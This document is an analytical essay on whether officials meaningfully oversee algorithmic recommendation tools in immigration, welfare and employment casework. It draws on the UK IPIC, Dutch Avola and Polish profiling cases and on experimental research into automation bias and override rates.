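The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which started as a pilot in 2016. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the tool's rules cover preparations for returning people to their countries, failed applications under the settlement scheme for Europeans, digital reporting conditions, and referrals to other departments for sanctions. The tool can also produce recommendations about the conditions set for people on immigration bail, who live in the community while the Home Office deals with their cases.

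The Home Office explained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) how the software works. Each "business rule" includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions. The software applies the rule to the widest possible pool of records, and managers can narrow the pool to suit their priorities. An official then gets the records in order of priority, each with a recommended next action. She accepts the recommendation if she considers the action appropriate and otherwise rejects it.

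Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained internal documents, including a data protection impact assessment, separate manuals for caseworkers and managers, and a training guide. It concludes from these that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but need not explain why they accept one, and argues that this design pushes officials to accept recommendations.

It makes sense to require officials to explain why they reject a recommendation, because managers can use the explanations to correct a bad rule. But the office requires no explanation when officials accept one, so the file of someone who faces enforcement may contain no reasons, even though reasons are recorded for people who are spared. Administrative law generally has the opposite priority, since the need for reasons is greatest when a decision harms someone. Lawyers for migrants quoted by Privacy International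 say that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons, and that the tool plays a part in decisions about people in detention. They also say they have seen no evidence that their clients are told about its use. Lawyers mostly see contested cases, so their accounts show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

The Home Office replies that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool", is not trained and does no profiling. It only makes recommendations, staff consider each one, and there are no targets for how many they accept or reject. The absence of targets counts in its favour, because an acceptance target would be hard to reconcile with any kind of oversight. But the difference in effort still affects an official with a long list, even if nobody counts her answers. It matters even less that the tool isn't trained, because a bare acceptance is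 poor evidence of meaningful human involvement, whatever kind of software made the recommendation.

In August 2025 the group submitted *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the ICO. The complaint also covers a tool for reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. In the 94-page submission, described by Computer Weekly, the group claims that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. This is one side's argument, although it draws on the Home Office's own documents. The rate at which caseworkers override recommendations would show whether the nudges work, but there seems to be no public figure for IPIC.

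### A wrong refusal traced on paper

Many Dutch public bodies list their algorithms in public registers. One city's register has an entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers assess whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola is a rule engine that applies the benefits legislation through coded rules that legal experts have checked. The city labels this use as high risk and stresses in the register that Avola does not decide anything by itself and that the caseworker has the final say.

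To find out what such an entry leaves out, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, worked with four city staff, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of the eight drew maps of everyone and everything that affects an Avola decision. The researchers then applied a method from safety engineering, which involves identifying a loss that must not happen, here the wrongful refusal of a benefit, listing the controls that should prevent it, and working out how each could fail when conditions are bad.

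In their first scenario, a record is out of date in the population register or in Suwinet, the network through which Dutch public bodies share data on work and income, perhaps because the claimant didn't report a change or because a server failed. Avola applies the rules correctly to the outdated record and recommends a refusal. The caseworker thinks the tool simply carries out the law, so she doesn't suspect an error and accepts the recommendation. As a result, the city refuses a benefit to someone who qualifies for it.

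The researchers also trace what happens if the claimant complains about the same mistake. The complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city may treat it as a single mishap, because its impact assessment doesn't track error rates and describes errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If nobody adds up the complaints, nobody asks the supplier for a correction. The claimant can turn to the ombudsman, who would learn from the impact assessment that "legal tests" take place before the software goes into use, but not what they consist of. A lawyer who wanted to sue would have no error figures to show a court.

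The researchers present this failure as hypothetical and report no claimant who lost a benefit this way. A member of the ombudsman's staff wrote the outdated record on a map as a possible problem. None of the eight participants was a caseworker, so the account of how the caseworker would think comes from earlier research on automation bias and from outsiders' expectations. The scenario shows that the refusal could go through even if every safeguard in the register existed, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

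The work is still useful to an office that wants to know what its caseworkers should check. Checking Avola's rules would not reveal this error, because the rules are right. The error is of the same kind as late wages in the comparison of two income figures, and the caseworker can find it only by asking the claimant or looking at a document from outside the system.

One participant from a civil society organisation suspected that a caseworker who disagrees with Avola might have to write a report, which quality assurance staff would then check. If so, disagreeing with the output would take more work than accepting it, as in Poland and at the Home Office, and the city's caseworkers would also have to satisfy the quality assurance staff.

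### The conditions side by side

| | Poland, job profiles (2014–2019) | United Kingdom, IPIC | Netherlands, Avola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | No figure; clerks mostly lacked time for detailed review | No public figure | No public figure; a participant suspected time pressure |
| Information shown | Answers to the questionnaire and a recommended profile; formula secret until 2016 | Records in order of priority, each with a recommended action | A recommendation based on coded legal rules and official records |
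| Effort needed to disagree | A justification; none needed to agree | An explanation; none needed to agree | Possibly a report that quality staff check |
| Override rate | Just under 1% early on; below 4% in later research | No public figure | No public figure |
| Who monitored overrides | The labour ministry, which wanted uniform decisions | Unclear; the Home Office says it sets no targets | Unclear; the city's impact assessment tracks no error rates |

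The most serious gap is the lack of data on how long officials spent on each case. The EDPS lists enough time for each review among its conditions for oversight, and an office could record how long a file stays open with very little effort. In all three countries, the software or the office recorded what the official decided, but the public learned almost nothing about how the official reached that decision.

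### What a low override rate can and cannot show

A low override rate doesn't prove that officials approve whatever the software proposes, because the outputs may be right. It is stronger evidence of automatic approval when more of the outputs are wrong.

The relationship is easy to write down. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong outputs that officials catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override by mistake. The override rate *r* is then

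*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An authority that publishes only *r* leaves three quantities unknown. But the second term of the formula can't be less than zero, so officials can have caught at most *r* divided by *e* of the errors. At the early Polish rate of 0.6%, the clerks could have caught every error if 0.5% of the recommended profiles were wrong. If 10% were wrong, they caught at most 6% of the errors at that rate, and at most 40% at the higher rate of 4%. A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either, since officials might be overriding correct outputs.

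It is hard to define a wrong profile in Poland because the statute asked only for "appropriate" help, but several facts suggest that a sizeable number were wrong. The ministry had fitted the formula to a target distribution, not to people's needs. When it moved the boundaries to reach the new target, it expected the change to affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, which it described as hundreds of thousands of people, even though nothing about those people had changed. Some of them were surely borderline cases in which either profile was defensible. But if clerks had really assessed each person, they would probably have disagreed with the software more often, either before or after the change.

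The case against the Polish system is therefore fairly strong, based more on the formula, the job centres' complaints and the lack of time than on the rate. Even so, the clerks who altered the answers exercised judgment, although their files appear in the statistics as agreement. For IPIC and Avola, neither *r* nor *e* is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials there check the outputs or merely sign them.

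An authority could roughly estimate all three unknowns by having experienced officials decide a random sample of files again without seeing the software's output, then comparing their results with the output and the original decision. The sample has to be large if errors are rare. With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 files would contain only about ten errors, too few to give a reliable estimate of the share that officials catch. Germany's tax offices already examine some returns at random to find out what their filter misses, and a benefits office could do the same with accepted flags. The reviewing officials can also be wrong, so two of them should look at each disputed file.

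Other records would help explain the result. Logs could show whether the official opened the file, for how long, and whether someone changed an answer just before or after the software produced its score. Such changes would reveal the kind of hidden overrides that Polish clerks made. Successful appeals are also evidence, but they come from people who knew they could appeal and had the energy to do so, and many claimants would never have learned that software was involved.

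An office could also test whether the effort of giving a reason discourages officials from rejecting outputs, by asking some teams for a one-line reason whichever way they decide. If those teams then rejected outputs much more often than the others, the old rejection rate was low partly because filling in a box was a nuisance. Researchers have studied similar questions in laboratory and survey experiments, but an office can run this test on its own files.

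Even a complete set of such data does not establish which decisions are correct. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studies caseworkers who can depart from an algorithm that recommends programmes for jobseekers based on their predicted risk of staying unemployed. The people at highest risk are not necessarily those a programme helps most, so an algorithm could predict that risk perfectly and still send the wrong people on a course. An official who overrides such a recommendation worsens the override rate but may improve the result, and only the jobseekers' later employment can show whether the result improved.

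## Experiments on whether officials catch wrong outputs

If an authority publishes only its override rate, outsiders can't tell how many outputs were wrong. In an experiment, researchers choose the wrong outputs themselves, so they can count how many people notice them. They can also show everyone the same advice but tell half the participants that it came from software and half that it came from a human expert, which separates the influence of the machine from the influence of advice in general.

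Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, leads people to reject a good output because it came from a machine. Automation bias can also lead people to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. Most oversight laws do little to prevent this, since a caseworker can override a flag only if there is one. Germany, which checks tax returns selected at random, is an exception.

Psychologists studied these errors in pilots and doctors long before public offices began using AI. In *Automation Bias*, a review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) calculated that people were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when a decision aid gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice. Results from public administration are more mixed.

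### Dutch officials and advice they already agreed with

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people made a decision about teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that human experts had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the experts.

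The researchers repeated the test with 904 people and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from software or experts. The researchers call following advice when it fits a stereotype "selective adherence". Statistics may suggest that an official who does this reviews outputs independently, because she rejects some of them, but her rejections mainly protect people outside the stereotyped group.

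The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. They too gave the algorithm no special deference, and this time showed no selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and had used a risk model that took nationality into account. They suggest that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and people tend to be more careful in a survey than when working through dozens of files in a morning.

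The comparison with human experts also limits what a benefits office can learn from the experiments, because it measures whether people trust a machine more than they trust a person. A caseworker who believes an algorithm's wrong flag as readily as a colleague's wrong tip shows no automation bias on this test, even though the tenant still loses his rent money.

Police officers behaved similarly. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgment, and explanations did not affect their trust. Officers like these would probably reject a strange recommendation, as lawmakers hope, but they would also reject a correct one that contradicted a prejudice.

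### Overseers of a discriminatory model

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's research centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany whose jobs involve choosing among applicants. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. None of the participants took part as a public official.

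Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people whom the researchers had earlier asked to add up numbers against the clock and to decide how much of a small loan to pay back. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, and 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. Another 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants what their model did and warned those who saw the generic model's recommendations that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

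The warned group followed the discriminatory model as readily as the other group followed the fair one, but neither group followed its model closely. Even when a model's overall grades for two applicants were two points apart, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Participants who decided without a model favoured women. The gap between men and women disappeared among those using the fair model, while those using the discriminatory model favoured men, and Italians also lost out.

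EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy workshop, concluded from this that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for overseers who have no rule on when to override, but it is weaker evidence about outputs that are simply wrong. The generic models were about 91% accurate and the fair ones 84.5%, and most participants would have earned more by following either kind every time. Anyone who rejected the generic model's advice out of fairness could expect to lose money.

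Gaudeul and colleagues also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Caseworkers rarely get such feedback either, since an office that wrongly stops a payment may never hear from the claimant.

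### Hotline staff and a faulty score

Officials handling real cases have done better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline decide which reports the county will investigate, and software gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the fault as a natural experiment and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

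*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examines four years of decisions by one county's staff. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county took up reports about Black and white children, but the workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. In interviews, the workers described looking at the whole report and allowing for information unavailable to the algorithm.

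This is the strongest evidence against the view that human oversight never works, because the staff were officials handling real children's cases. Unlike many caseworkers, they also had information that was not in the score, which came from the caller. The housing caseworker has only the file and the flag until she writes to the tenant. People probably catch errors mainly when they have a source of information apart from the software, although neither study tested this directly.

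### What researchers have found since 2025

Newer studies mostly examine when people over-rely on software. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified a military target on their own, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, and their judgment was less prone to distortion. The researchers think military education and the academy's teaching about AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey.

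The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions that carried an AI label. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones if correcting took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Clerks in Poland had to justify overriding an output but not accepting one, and the experiment makes it more plausible that such a rule by itself lowers the override rate.

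Language models raise a further difficulty because, as Kahn and colleagues note, AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance in the United States, mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate. However, looking up rules is only part of a caseworker's job, and a rule is easier to check than a summary of someone's circumstances.

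Habit may make such errors harder to spot. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article drawing on his own experiments, Spatola (2026) reports that people came to rely more over time on assistance that gave direct answers than on assistance that supported their thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. If so, a pilot lasting a few weeks will make oversight look better than it will be after a year.

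### How far the experiments resemble casework

Many of the older studies tested people with no reason to care. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who judged matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no automation bias. In another online study about reoffending, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) found that participants spent less than ten seconds on most cases.

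Officials are experts on the benefits they administer, but they may still miss wrong outputs when they are rushed. Online workers rush because the platform pays them by the task, and a caseworker with a daily target has a similar reason to hurry. Experiments in which experts review a handful of cases with nobody waiting may show more about what officials can do than about what they will do on a normal day.

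| Study | Participants | Task | Resemblance to casework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, third experiment | 1,345 Dutch civil servants | Decision about teachers | Fairly close, but no real person was affected |
| Selten and colleagues | Dutch police officers | Recommendations from a mock policing system | Close to their own job, far from benefits |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking, not officials | Choosing between applicants | Some, but without a statute or a duty to give reasons |
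| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, not yet officers | Identifying a target | Little |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Hotline staff of a US county | Real reports of child abuse | Actual casework, but not an experiment that researchers designed |

None of these studies covers an official who suspends a benefit and has to sign a statement of reasons.

### What helps people check

An office can make the official record her own view before she sees the output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of slowing people down, such as making them wait for the advice, on 199 online participants who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. These designs reduced over-reliance significantly compared with showing the advice and an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, but participants gave the worst ratings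 to the designs that worked best. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that research on human control usually centres on the operator and neglects whether the person affected can question the decision.

If benefits officials judged each file before seeing the software's output, this would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save. An office could still require them to do so for a random share of files.

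Lawmakers favour explanations over other measures, but the experimental results are disappointing. Explanations made no difference to the Dutch police officers. The overseers in the Commission's experiment could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the discriminatory grades still influenced them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) report five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. An explanation reduced over-reliance when it made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. Spatola adds that users also need a reason to check. A note that "the employer reported €400 more than the tenant declared in March" makes checking much easier because the caseworker can compare it with a payslip. A list of factors with numerical weights probably does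 not.

Explanations may do more for fairness than for accuracy, as the title of *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, suggests. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is a poor measure because agreeing with correct advice is not bias.

Training works better if people see the system make mistakes. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people practise running a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the computer's advice significantly more thoroughly, though some checking remained incomplete. However, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that training or instructions cannot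 prevent automation bias, and that it also affects experts and teams.

A short online course might move officials from distrusting AI to trusting it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people with the least experience of AI tended slightly towards distrust, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among people who knew a lot.

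Workload has one of the largest measured effects on whether people notice errors. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced Complacency*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while software monitored the instruments. Participants whose software was equally reliable throughout noticed only about 33% of its failures, while those whose software varied in reliability noticed about 82%. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very well in either condition. Flying a simulated aircraft is very different from reviewing a housing file, but the results suggest that officials who must review many files while answering the telephone may miss wrong outputs.

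Better software can make oversight worse. In a hypothetical example, if a model is wrong in 10% of cases and officials catch half of the errors, 5% of all cases end in a wrong decision. If a better model is wrong in only 2% of cases, but officials have mostly stopped checking and catch a tenth of the errors, 1.8% do. An authority might reasonably prefer the better model, but the few people it harms would get almost no help from officials.

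In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found fewer errors among people whom they held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Participants faced social rather than legal sanctions, and the task again resembled flying. An office that holds its staff accountable mainly for speed shouldn't expect the same benefit. Requiring a written statement of reasons may not have this effect either, because an official can write one after accepting the flag.

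### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies and found that they all assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively. Earlier studies suggested to him that people cannot. He argued that the policies therefore fail and also make it easier to adopt bad software, because an authority can answer any complaint about a faulty model by pointing to the official who reviews it. He also argued that when something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the agency and the vendor.

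Green would therefore shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show with empirical evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Green's own research gives another reason for caution, unrelated to wrong outputs. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to decide on government loans or pretrial release. Seeing a risk score improved people's predictions but also changed how much weight they gave to risk, which cut the amount of aid by 8.3% in the loans setting. A housing caseworker who sees a high fraud score may similarly forget that the statute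 also lets her wait for payslips.

Green relied heavily on experiments with lay people, and the results from Allegheny County suggest that trained officials can do better. This weakens his claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms, but it hardly affects his proposal. If oversight works in some offices and fails in others, that is a good reason to make each authority find out whether its own oversight works.

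The more serious objection is that his rule compares an official using software to a perfect decision-maker. An office without software never has to prove that its caseworkers decide well, and the professionals in the Commission's experiment discriminated by gender without any input from a model. A fair test would compare how well the same official decides with and without the software.

### Institutions that distrust their overseers

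Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and would design institutions to account for it. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he borrows from democratic theory, in which voters limit terms of office and let courts review decisions rather than rely on the virtue of the people they elect. His principles for overseers include giving reasons, serving for limited periods, deciding collectively, being open to challenge in court and working transparently. He also separates overseers whose part is necessary for the decision from those who correct it afterwards, because they need different safeguards. A caseworker who signs a decision is the first kind, and an appeals officer is the second.

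In a benefits office, this might mean rotating the staff who review flags, so that nobody grows too used to the software, and having a colleague decide some files independently. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the proposal than for others. Accountability reduced errors in the laboratory, but Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well, so two reviewers who both see the flag first may make the same mistake.

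Laux and Green agree that the institution matters more than the individual, but Green would keep the software out until the agency has evidence, while Laux's principles would mostly operate once it is in use. Green's approach seems better for a system that can stop someone's rent money, because claimants shouldn't be harmed before the agency finds out that its reviewers don't check outputs properly. Laux's safeguards are still necessary afterwards, particularly if officials become less vigilant over time.

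Current law does not fully require either. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act's rule on automation bias binds the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's office. They want technical standards to refer to the latest research and both provider and deployer to be accountable. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece, goes further and calls for compulsory tests. It cites its writers' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

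### How an office could test its reviewers

An office could carry out such a test by planting wrong flags among real ones and counting how many its caseworkers reject. It would randomly assign caseworkers either to normal working conditions or to a measure such as judging first, and a supervisor would withdraw each planted flag before any letter went out. The number of planted flags per group, *n*, depends on the average catch rate *p* and the difference *d* that the office wants to be able to detect:

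*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

This common rule of thumb gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%, *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, so the office needs about 100 planted flags in each group. Fifty caseworkers with four planted flags each would supply that number, but the office would need somewhat more caseworkers because files handled by the same person are not independent.

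The office would have to plant errors rarely, or the test would overstate how well caseworkers catch them. People notice more failures when a system is visibly unreliable, so a caseworker who sees a bad flag every day will be more alert than one who sees two a year. The errors would also have to be realistic, such as late wages or another person's payroll number, rather than obvious, such as a pensioner with a child's birth date.

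An office can plant errors to test caseworkers only where it knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier note that identifying the unbiased outcome of an oversight decision is often difficult and may be impossible. A test can count how many caseworkers find out that an employer paid wages late. When caseworkers choose between suspending payment and waiting, the office could only compare their choices with and without the flag.
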